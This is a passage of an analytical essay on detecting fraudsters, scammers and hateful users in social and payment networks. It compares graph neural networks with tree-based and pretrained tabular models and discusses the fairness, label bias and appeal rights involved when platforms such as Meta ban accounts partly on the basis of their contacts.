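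Grad first uses labelled accounts to learn representations of users in which those with the same label lie close together. It then shuffles all users into random groups of 32, which breaks up their original neighbourhoods. A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, creates new ties within each group, favouring ties between similar users. Finally, Grad applies filters like BWGNN's to both the original and the new ties, with a learned weight for each set.

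The larger of two WeChat Pay datasets has 441,640 users, 0.33% of them fraudsters. Grad's average precision was 90.1%, compared with 76.2% for BWGNN and 61.2% for a GCN. Without the new ties, its score fell to 63.6%. In a live test on the platform, Grad scored 88.0%, compared with 79.1% for the better of the two models already in use.

These are large gains on a real platform, but a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that uses only each account's features, scored 83.2% on the same data. That was better than BWGNN, so about half of Grad's advantage over BWGNN could be achieved without using ties. The result also suggests that most of the fraudsters could be identified from their own features, despite the imitation.

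Yang, Cheng and colleagues report that the homophily of fraudsters rose from 26.5% in the original WeChat Pay network to over 80% with the new ties. The starting figure is hard to interpret because they also report a homophily of only 54.2% for benign users, which is difficult to reconcile with a fraud rate of 0.33%. They do not say how many of the fraudsters Grad found originally had no fraudulent neighbours.

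In the invented network, ties based on similarity mostly help detect isolated harmful accounts whose own features already look suspicious. Suppose we link each account to those with the most similar feature value. Near a value of 3, about 48% of all accounts are harmful, so an isolated harmful account with that value gains many harmful neighbours. Near a value of 2, only about 4% are harmful, so a harmful account there still has mostly benign neighbours.

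DPF-GFD, the model of He, Gan and Yu, uses a similar idea. It applies BWGNN's filters to the original network and a smoothing filter to a second network, in which each node has ties to those with the most similar features. XGBoost, a method that adds up the answers of many small decision trees, then makes the classification. The table gives average precision in percent on four financial datasets:

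| | Company reports | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWGNN | 23.7 | 51.0 | 39.7 | 3.4 |
| XGBoost, own features only | 42.5 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 2.7 |
| XGBoost on a GCN's output | 21.6 | 61.7 | 50.5 | 3.2 |
| DPF-GFD | 45.4 | 76.8 | 78.2 | 3.5 |

On the first three datasets, XGBoost without using any ties closed about 90% of the gap between BWGNN and DPF-GFD. Replacing its original features with the GCN's averaged output made the results there much worse, because averaging had clearly destroyed information. He, Gan and Yu rightly note that their two networks still improve on XGBoost, but the gain is two to three percentage points. They do not break down the results for fraudsters by neighbourhood.

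### Fraudsters who write like ordinary users

Similarity is least useful when fraudsters also copy the way benign users write. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMERA*, address this case without any labels. A language model turns each account's text into a list of numbers, and three "experts" subtract different expectations from it:

- a graph expert subtracts a summary of the account and its neighbours
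- a semantic expert subtracts a reconstruction from a compressed version of the account's own text
- a global expert subtracts a prediction based on the average account

CAMERA weights the three differences for each account according to the account's own text and its neighbours' average, because unusual ties may be a better sign of fraud in one community and unusual language in another. It then adds the weighted differences to the account's description. The model is trained on the assumption that fraudsters are rare, so it learns to give most accounts a small total, and an account with a large total is suspicious.

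CAMERA's AUC was between 58% and 65% on four datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Three methods that adjust for suspicious ties did nearly as well on a Reddit network, at 61% to 64%, but scored only 44% to 48% on an Instagram network. With its graph expert alone, CAMERA had an AUC of 58% to 61%, so most of its detection ability came from differences between accounts and their neighbours. The results are averages and do not show whether the detected accounts had benign neighbours.

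Pan and colleagues also do not explain how they derived the fraud labels for their Reddit and Instagram networks. The networks come from *Can GNN be Good Adapter for LLMs?* (2024), which set the task of recognising popular Reddit users and commercial Instagram users. It defines a popular user as one whose average post score is above the median. *GLBench* (2024), which Pan and colleagues name as their source, keeps these labels. If their Instagram "fraudsters" are simply commercial accounts, the results on that network have little to do with detecting harmful accounts.

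### From payments and reviews to social accounts

As with the citation networks, the ways these models fail should carry over to social platforms, but the size of the gains probably won't.

Results from one network may not apply to another, partly because ties represent different things. A payment transfers money, while a follow requires neither money nor the other person's consent. In the Yelp data, each node is a review, and a tie can mean that the same person wrote both reviews. The writer of a fake review doesn't have to persuade a genuine user to accept such a tie. CARE-GNN's success on Yelp is therefore weak evidence that it would detect scammers who befriend their victims.

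Financial and social networks also differ in their account features. Financial data include amounts, times and transaction counts, which may reveal fraud even when the network does not. A social platform looking for groomers or scammers often has to rely on text, which is easier to disguise, so a model that keeps an account's own features intact will probably find fewer isolated accounts there than in financial data.

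The datasets also differ in what they count as harmful. In the data on borrowers, "fraud" means at least one overdue repayment, which need not involve deception. The WeChat Pay data best match the problem of isolated scammers, because they concern people who deliberately deceive others and try to look ordinary. But the ties in those data are transactions, and a model that finds payment fraud may not find harassment or hate.

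### Trees with neighbour summaries

The strongest challenge to specialised GNNs came from a much simpler method. Tang and colleagues calculated the average features of each node's neighbours, then averaged again to include nodes further away. They placed these summaries next to the node's own features and gave the whole list to an ensemble of decision trees:

score(u) = trees([own features, one-step summary, two-step summary])

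The list is almost the same as H2GCN's, so this method also keeps an account's own features separate from its neighbours' features, but it uses a different classifier. A decision tree can first check whether the neighbours look benign and then apply a separate cut-off to the account's own feature, while a linear rule uses the same weights for every account. Trees could therefore learn a suitable rule for isolated accounts if the training data contain enough of them.

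Four of the ten datasets concern accounts on social or question-answering platforms. "Unusual" does not always mean harmful in them, since some accounts in the question-answering data had merely become inactive. The table gives average precision in percent after tuning:

| | Reddit | Weibo | Questions | T-Social | Average of nine, without T-Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, own features only | 5.6 | 94.5 | 16.2 | 16.6 | 55.0 |
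| GCN | 4.6 | 94.6 | 14.1 | 76.4 | 36.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 5.6 | 94.0 | 17.5 | 75.3 | 49.3 |
| BWGNN | 8.3 | 94.0 | 18.6 | 78.9 | 49.6 |
| GHRN | 4.7 | 95.3 | 18.3 | 86.8 | 49.6 |
| XGBoost with neighbour summaries | 5.3 | 97.1 | 18.2 | 97.3 | 59.0 |

In Tang and colleagues' study, XGBoost had a higher average score than every GNN, even without using the ties between accounts. Adding summaries of each account's neighbours raised its average by another four points. After tuning, GraphSAGE scored nearly as high on average as the more elaborate, specialised BWGNN and GHRN. Its only adaptation to this problem is to keep an account's own features separate from its neighbours' features.

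T-Social, a network of 5.8 million accounts linked by friendships, is the exception to the pattern that an account's own features are enough. Adding summaries of each account's neighbours raised XGBoost's score from 17% to 97%, and even the plain GCN did well. Most of the unusual accounts in T-Social must therefore have neighbours that help identify them, so it is a poor test of detecting accounts whose neighbours look like everyone else's.

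Tang and colleagues suggest that trees did well because unusual nodes form several scattered groups among normal ones. Trees can draw a separate boundary around each group, while GNNs tend to draw smooth, simple boundaries. They found GNNs more competitive when the features came from text, as they often do on social platforms, so the advantage of trees may be smaller for hateful users or scammers than for payment fraud.

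Newer models have outperformed these trees. In *Tabular Foundation Models are Strong Graph Anomaly Detectors*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) used models pretrained on many artificial tables. The input for each node consisted of its own features, BWGNN-style summaries of its surroundings, its number of ties and its position in the network. Each model then received 100 labelled nodes as examples and classified the rest without further training.

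With 100 labels, the best version averaged 72.3% over four datasets, compared with 61.7% for SpaceGNN, a specialised GNN from 2025, and 57.0% for XGBoost with neighbour summaries. On T-Social, one version scored 7% using only the nodes' own features and 78% once Liu, He and colleagues added the neighbour summaries. So specialised GNNs had caught up with tree-based models on these four datasets, but a general-purpose model with good summaries did better than either.

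Perosino and colleagues repeated the comparison in November 2026 on 17 datasets. Without tuning, the pretrained approach averaged 39.0%, a random forest (another ensemble of trees) with neighbour summaries averaged 33.2%, and the best GNN averaged 29.9%. The random forest's lead was statistically clear over only three of the six GNNs they tested.

In these tests, each model learned from only 20 unusual nodes. If a tenth of a platform's harmful accounts are isolated, a random sample of 20 contains two of them on average and none about 12% of the time. Even a very flexible model can hardly learn a special rule for isolated accounts from so few examples.

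### Unusual nodes among normal neighbours

Nine of the 17 datasets contain artificial anomalies, and one type closely resembles an isolated harmful account. Researchers create it by giving a node the features of another node but leaving its ties unchanged, so it has unfamiliar features while almost all its neighbours are normal. Perosino and colleagues report results for this type separately, which is the closest these studies come to measuring performance on isolated accounts.

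BWGNN and GHRN had an average precision of about 35% on these nodes, compared with 5% to 6% for the untuned trees with neighbour summaries. This gap was not visible in the overall averages. Filters that preserve differences between neighbours seem to have an advantage over trees on nodes that differ from those around them.

The result is less impressive because of how researchers create the nodes. The standard procedure copies features from the most different of 50 random nodes, which tends to select nodes with unusually large feature values. A score based only on the overall size of a node's features, without using ties or training, reached 41%. BWGNN may therefore have been detecting extreme values instead of mismatches between nodes and their neighbours.

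Perosino and colleagues tested this by replacing a node's features with those of a single random node, so that the new features were normal for the network as a whole and unusual only among the altered node's neighbours. BWGNN and both kinds of tree ensemble did little better than guessing. A scammer who writes like an ordinary user is closer to this harder case than to the standard one, although the scammer's targets may share traits that a randomly altered node's neighbours do not.

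A mismatch was sometimes detectable. In a Reddit network, a pretrained tabular model scored about 20% on altered nodes, compared with roughly 2% for guessing, even when the copied features were of normal size.

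## Network evidence in moderation decisions

A moderation system that judges accounts by their contacts can clear an offender whose contacts are respectable, and it can penalise a benign user whose contacts include offenders. Such a user might be a victim, an offender's brother, a journalist who follows hate groups for work, or someone in a forum that offenders also use. Scoring accounts by a vote among their neighbours can produce both errors at once, by ranking a scammer's target as more suspicious than the scammer.

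The second error is common in the Twitter data on hateful users. For every five hateful users it caught, Ahmed and colleagues' best model wrongly flagged about three benign users with hateful neighbours. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because five of the 20 false positives the researchers read were hateful users mislabelled as benign.

A platform is likely to hear much more about wrongful penalties than about wrongful clearances. People who lose their accounts notice at once and can appeal. When a platform wrongly clears an offender, nobody appeals, and the victims may not know that it ever assessed the account. A company that judges its system by its appeals will therefore miss the wrongful clearances.

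### What network evidence adds

Words are often ambiguous, and an account's surroundings can help clarify their meaning. Mishra and colleagues point out that abusive users invent slang or use ordinary words as slurs, and that how the rest of a community uses a term can reveal what it means. In one of the studies they review, adding profiles built from follow ties raised F1 from 72% to 83% on sexist tweets and from 72% to 75% on racist ones. Some of this gain may come from recognising authors, since a handful of people wrote all the racist tweets in that collection. Das and colleagues found a similar advantage on Gab and Twitter, where the hateful users caught only by the graph neural network used few recognised hate terms.

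Network models still miss coded abuse. Ahmed and colleagues read 20 hateful users whom their best model had missed, and attributed 12 of the misses to the model and the other eight to labelling errors. About four of the 12 expressed hate without hateful words, for example by praising a violent attack, and about three targeted groups that seldom appear in the training data, such as old people.

Network evidence may also protect benign users whose dialect a text model mistakes for hate. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on African-American users, whom earlier hate detectors had flagged too often. Their best network model produced no false positives in this group, compared with 26 for a neural network that used only text and profile data.

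The group has only 136 users. Eight are labelled hateful, so 128 could be false positives. Zero errors among 128 people is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 2%, but the difference between 0 and 26 is still much too large to be due to chance. The researchers selected these users with a model that recognises African-American dialect, and kept only those who scored above 80% on average and passed a manual check. The result therefore applies to people who write in a strongly marked dialect, and may not hold for African-American users in general.

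A more serious problem appears in the accuracy figures. The best model classified 94.2% of the 136 users correctly, which means about eight errors. None of these was a false positive, so the model must have missed all eight users labelled hateful. The same calculation for the other models gives the last column of this table:

| | Benign African-American users flagged (of 128) | Other benign users flagged | Hateful African-American users found (of 8) |
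|---|---|---|---|
| Text and profile only | 26 | 14.8% | 8 |
| With hand-made network features | 13 | 10.5% | 2 |
| GraphSAGE, maximum over neighbours | 5 | 15.7% | about 2 |
| GraphSAGE, attention | 1 | 15.3% | about 1 |
| GraphSAGE, average over neighbours | 0 | 11.1% | 0 |

The best model seems to have called every African-American user benign. A rule that ignored their posts altogether would have scored the same.

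Ahmed and colleagues expected the network to help because African-American users tend to connect with one another, so a model can infer a user's community without anyone stating it. The model may have learned that this community is benign rather than learning to interpret its members' language better. If so, it was still judging users by their associations, though in their favour.

Eight users are too few to settle this. Ahmed and colleagues judged half of the eight labels to be mistakes, probably because annotators misread the dialect, and some of the others were arguably offensive rather than hateful. "Benign" was the right answer for those users. The text model was also simple by current standards, since it averaged fixed lists of numbers for each word. A modern language model might make far fewer than 26 errors without using social ties.

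The study's standard of fairness, predictive equality, cannot detect the problem. It requires equal false positive rates across groups, and this rate is calculated only from benign users, so a model can meet the standard while missing every offender in a group. The false positive rates of 0% and 11.1% are not strictly equal either. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a society might accept the gap to make up for past bias.

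### Objections to judging people by their community

Mishra and colleagues would rather use community information to interpret a comment than to classify its author. A platform that labels a user abusive may shut them out of harmless conversations as well, including attempts to make amends. The researchers also worry that people who notice the detector is stricter with a certain community can report its members' harmless comments and expect it to classify them as abusive. A profile built from someone's ties can also reveal beliefs or a role in a community that the person never made public.

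Judging comments rather than accounts seems right for hate speech but harder to apply to fraud or grooming, where each message may look harmless and the harm lies in the pattern of messages. In those cases, a platform has to assess the account.

Text models also make unfair generalisations about groups, as the 26 false positives show, but network evidence is harder for the accused person to contest. They can explain a post they wrote, but to answer an accusation based on their contacts, they would need to know which contacts the system counted and why it classified them as harmful. The platform may be unable to tell them without exposing those contacts' private information.

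### Labels collected along ties

Moderators who find a harmful account often look next at the accounts connected to it. This is an efficient way to find more harmful accounts, but it biases any detector trained on the results.

In the split version of the invented network, 50 harmful accounts connect only to one another and 50 connect only to benign accounts. Suppose moderators know one account in the cluster and check the neighbours of every harmful account they find. If the cluster is connected, they will eventually find all 50 of its members but none of the isolated harmful accounts, which they then label benign along with everyone else.

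A team that trusted scores based on these labels would choose the worse of two detectors. The first flags only the cluster, and its measured precision and recall are both 100%, although it misses half of the harmful accounts. The second flags all 100 harmful accounts and no benign ones. Its measured recall is also 100%, but its measured precision is only 50%, because the 50 isolated accounts count as false positives. Training on these labels has the same problem, since the model is given the isolated accounts as examples of benign behaviour.

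Real datasets are less extreme, though the Twitter and Gab samples probably also underrepresented isolated hateful users. Mishra and colleagues warn of a related bias. If a dataset includes abusive comments only from users who are close to one another, homophily looks more useful for detection than it is.

Random sampling avoids the bias but requires a lot of reviewing when harm is rare. If one account in 100,000 belongs to a groomer, reviewers would have to read about ten million accounts to find 100 examples. Reports from the people an account contacts require less reviewing and do not depend on the account's ties to known offenders. However, they miss some cases, because a child may not recognise grooming or may be afraid to report it.

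### Facebook's Deep Entity Classification

*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen et al., 2021) describes a Facebook system that classifies accounts almost entirely by what they are connected to. It gives each account more than 20,000 features, which summarise the users, groups, photos, devices and internet addresses linked to it, usually up to two steps away. One such feature is the average age of the account's friends. The system deliberately leaves out the account's own features, partly because offenders can easily change them and partly because a model can come to rely on them too heavily. For example, an experimental spam detector learned to classify almost everyone who posted a link as a spammer.

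The system had an AUC of 0.90 on accounts that Facebook's earlier checks had let through, compared with 0.81 for a model of each account's own behaviour. In a test with equal numbers of abusive and benign accounts, it found 50% of the abusive ones at 95% precision, a level of precision the behaviour model could not reach at any cut-off. Over a month of live use, human reviewers confirmed at least 97% of the flags they sampled. Xu and colleagues estimate that 3.8% of active accounts were abusive during the study, and that the figure would have been 5.2% without the system.

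The system that led Facebook to disable hundreds of millions of accounts is the strongest evidence that network signals work at full scale. At that scale, even a small error rate can affect many people. With a precision of 97% to 98%, every 100 million disabled accounts would include two to three million benign ones, before any appeals.

The study by Xu and colleagues is much weaker evidence about isolated harmful accounts. They do not report recall by type of neighbour. They also exclude real people who break the rules from their own, unhacked accounts, because they consider these cases relatively few and say other systems deal with them. Many harassers, hateful users and groomers would fall into that group. The system is less effective on accounts with few connections, which Xu and colleagues consider less harmful. That is reasonable for spam, but a groomer or blackmailer can do great harm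 with a single contact.

The training data contain some of the label bias described above. The first stage of training used about 260 million accounts labelled benign, which were random active accounts minus those already known to be abusive. If 3.8% of them were undetected abusive accounts, the model was trained on roughly ten million wrong labels. A second stage used 240,000 randomly sampled accounts that human reviewers had labelled, which probably corrected some of the bias.

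Facebook removed each user's own age, gender and country from the model to reduce unfairness. But the features include the age and gender mix of a user's friends, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook uses machine learning to detect fake accounts*. People tend to befriend others of their own age, so the model can still largely infer a user's age. Xu and colleagues found no group in their data for which performance differed significantly, and Facebook watches certain groups for a rise in false positives.

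They also consider whether someone could get a benign user banned by surrounding that user with abusive accounts. They think this would be difficult, because friend requests the user has not accepted do not count and one bad tie is not enough. If it did happen, the user could ask for human review.

### Linked accounts and unexplained bans

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also has rules about association. A 2024 version of its policy allowed it to restrict or disable accounts "closely linked" with a network that breaks the rules. According to Meta's *Disabling accounts*, it may also act on signals such as liking or saving content that breaks the rules, or belonging to groups it has removed for severe violations, including child sexual exploitation. Liking a post is the user's own act, so it is better evidence than a friendship. Group membership is harder to interpret, since members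 may have joined for different reasons or never seen the offending posts.

"Linked" can also mean that one person owns several accounts, in which case banning all of them is not guilt by association. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered such a case in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (June 2026). Meta had permanently disabled an Instagram account that posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. It had also disabled other accounts linked to the same user, two of which had targeted the journalist. The Board upheld the ban on the main account.

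Acting against linked accounts causes problems when the link is wrong or the accounts belong to different people. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that people had lost their Facebook profiles after strangers' spam accounts on Instagram somehow became linked to them. ABC7 Chicago's *Facebook, Instagram pages disabled after being wrongly accused of 'child endangerment'* describes an Indiana mother who had been trying since October 2025 to recover her own accounts and her daughter's linked page. In the Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal*, one user asks the Board to stop Meta from automatically disabling linked accounts without reviewing each one separately. These individual complaints do not show how often such problems occur.

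Many more people complained in 2026 about unexplained Meta bans. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, describes a couple who lost an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers over alleged fraud, and a community organiser whom Meta accused of posting child exploitation material after hackers seized her accounts. More than 60,000 users signed a petition for explanations and human review. Meta replied that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that older tools had banned the five accounts reporters asked about. The 13% figure is relative, so it does not show how many benign users lose their accounts or whether some groups lose them more often.

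*This Toronto woman was kicked off Instagram and she doesn't know why* (Foran, 2026) describes a woman who had used Instagram for 16 years and learned only that she had posted something against the rules. A second account she opened was also banned. *Meta restores LGBTQ+ Instagram accounts after unexplained suspensions* (Wells, 2026) covers venues, publications and community figures. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that unexplained bans often hit queer and progressive accounts, which has led critics to accuse Meta of censorship. Nobody has shown that network ties caused these bans. A detector that penalised people for their community could produce this pattern, but so could a text model that misreads certain words, or a campaign of malicious reports.

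In one case, Meta attributed a suspension to the accounts' activity, not their network ties. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that an American protest movement's accounts had set off a security system through their "reading" activity. Without that explanation, outsiders could easily have taken the suspension for censorship or a penalty by association.

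### Reasons and appeals in the European Union

When a platform suspends or closes an account over content that is illegal or against its terms, Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires it to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on and any use of automated means. Article 20 requires most platforms to let users complain free of charge for at least six months, and bars them from deciding these complaints by automated means alone.

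If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified out-of-court settlement body. InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) explains that the platform usually pays most of the cost and must cooperate, but does not have to follow the decision. The user can still go to court. The German regulator received more than 2,000 complaints under the Act in 2025, most often about restrictions without adequate reasons, and opened 26 proceedings.

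Article 17 covers restrictions based on information the user provided, so it arguably does not cover a ban based only on the user's contacts. Even where a platform must give reasons, "your account resembles accounts that break our rules" would give the user no specific allegation to answer. A platform that has to state the facts behind its decisions therefore has a practical reason to base them on an account's own conduct and to use ties mainly to decide which accounts to review.

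These rights also belong mostly to the person who lost the account, and do less for someone being harassed by an offender who was wrongly cleared. The Act lets people report illegal content and challenge a refusal to remove it, but they have to notice the content first.

### A decision procedure

A platform can limit both errors by assessing an account's conduct and its network separately until a person has reviewed any conflict between them. Suppose 10,000 accounts include 50 harmful ones with mostly harmful neighbours, 50 harmful ones with only benign neighbours, and 50 benign ones (journalists, relatives and victims) with mostly harmful neighbours. As before, the conduct score has a mean of 3 for harmful accounts and 0 for benign ones, with a standard deviation of 1.

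One option is the combined GraphSAGE rule, which adds ten times the neighbours' average to the account's own score and flags anything above 9. The alternative is to treat conduct as suspicious above 2.5, treat the network as suspicious if most neighbours are harmful, and send every disagreement to a reviewer:

| | Accounts | Flagged by the combined score | Suspicious on both separate scores | Sent to review |
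|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, mostly harmful neighbours | 50 | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Harmful, only benign neighbours | 50 | 0 | 0 | 35 |
| Benign, mostly harmful neighbours | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Other benign accounts | 9,850 | 2 | 0 | 61 |

The combined score flags half of the 100 harmful accounts and an equal number of benign ones. With separate scores, reviewers read 161 accounts. If they made no mistakes, the platform would find 85 of the harmful accounts and wrongly penalise almost nobody. If they misjudged a tenth of the cases, it would find about 80 and penalise about 11 benign users.

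The numbers are invented, and no study of hateful users, bots or fake accounts appears to have tested such a procedure on isolated harmful accounts. The evidence for separate scores is indirect. Models that keep an account's own features separate from its neighbours' tend to do better than models that average them, but they usually combine the two again before classifying the account.

Benign contacts should never cancel strong direct evidence, such as an explicit threat. Even a properly weighted combination of all the evidence would hardly ever let contacts outweigh a threat. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 harmful accounts were isolated, having benign neighbours multiplied the odds of harm by about 0.6, so if a post raised the odds a thousandfold, the two together would still raise them about 600-fold. The rule guards against badly chosen weights, which are likely when nobody knows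 how many harmful accounts are isolated. The case for it rests on arithmetic, not a field trial, and some models may not need it. On Gab, for example, the GNN that Das and colleagues tested usually reacted to hateful text even when the user had benign neighbours.

A suspicious network alone should lead to a review of the account's conduct, not to a penalty. In the example, reviewing the 96 accounts with suspicious conduct and clean networks finds 35 offenders, while reviewing the 65 with clean conduct and suspicious networks finds 15. The first group has a higher share of offenders, and the second includes nearly all the journalists, relatives and victims, so a platform with few reviewers has reason to start with the first.

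Reports from recipients can reveal what neither score detects. In the Oversight Board case, Meta failed to review the bullseye posts promptly and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board observed that a user without such connections would have had no recourse. This is good evidence that recipients sometimes have information that the system lacks, but it is a single case. Reports are also unreliable in aggregate; on Tuenti, for example, few reported accounts deserved suspension. A report should therefore prompt a review but never determine its outcome. Similar reports from several people who do not know one another probably deserve priority, since they are harder to explain as a private quarrel. A platform could check these reports against the reported account's pattern of requests and contacts.

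Human review is better supported in principle than by measurements of its accuracy. The Oversight Board recommends giving it priority in edge cases, which would naturally include conflicts between a user's conduct and the network evidence. But in the Twitter data, Ahmed and colleagues found labelling errors among the missed users, and a third of these errors concerned African-American users whose dialect annotators had apparently misread. If Meta's figure of 13% is right, reviewers may also make more errors than its newest tools on ordinary cases. Reviewers should at least see the conversation around a post, and judging the conduct before seeing the network score might keep the score from swaying them.

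The Board found that Instagram has no temporary suspensions for breaking the rules, only limits on live broadcasting and then a permanent ban. In doubtful cases, a reversible step such as limiting messages to strangers would reduce the harm from either penalizing a harmless account or missing a harmful one. This is an inference from the harm each error causes, since none of these studies compared penalties.

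Finally, a platform should publish its recall separately for harmful accounts with few, some and many harmful neighbours. Facebook's methods suggest that this is feasible for common kinds of abuse. Xu and colleagues describe reviewers labelling 20,000 random accounts a day to estimate how much abuse all of Facebook's systems had missed. With 3.8% of accounts abusive, the reviewers would find about 760 missed accounts a day, or 23,000 a month. If a tenth of these were isolated, the platform would have 2,300 examples to compare with the isolated accounts it had caught. Undiscovered offenders among the neighbours would still distort the figures somewhat.

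For a harm that affects one account in 100,000, the same month of reviewing would find only about six cases. The platform would have to rely on confirmed reports from victims instead, and publish the figure with a warning that some victims never report.
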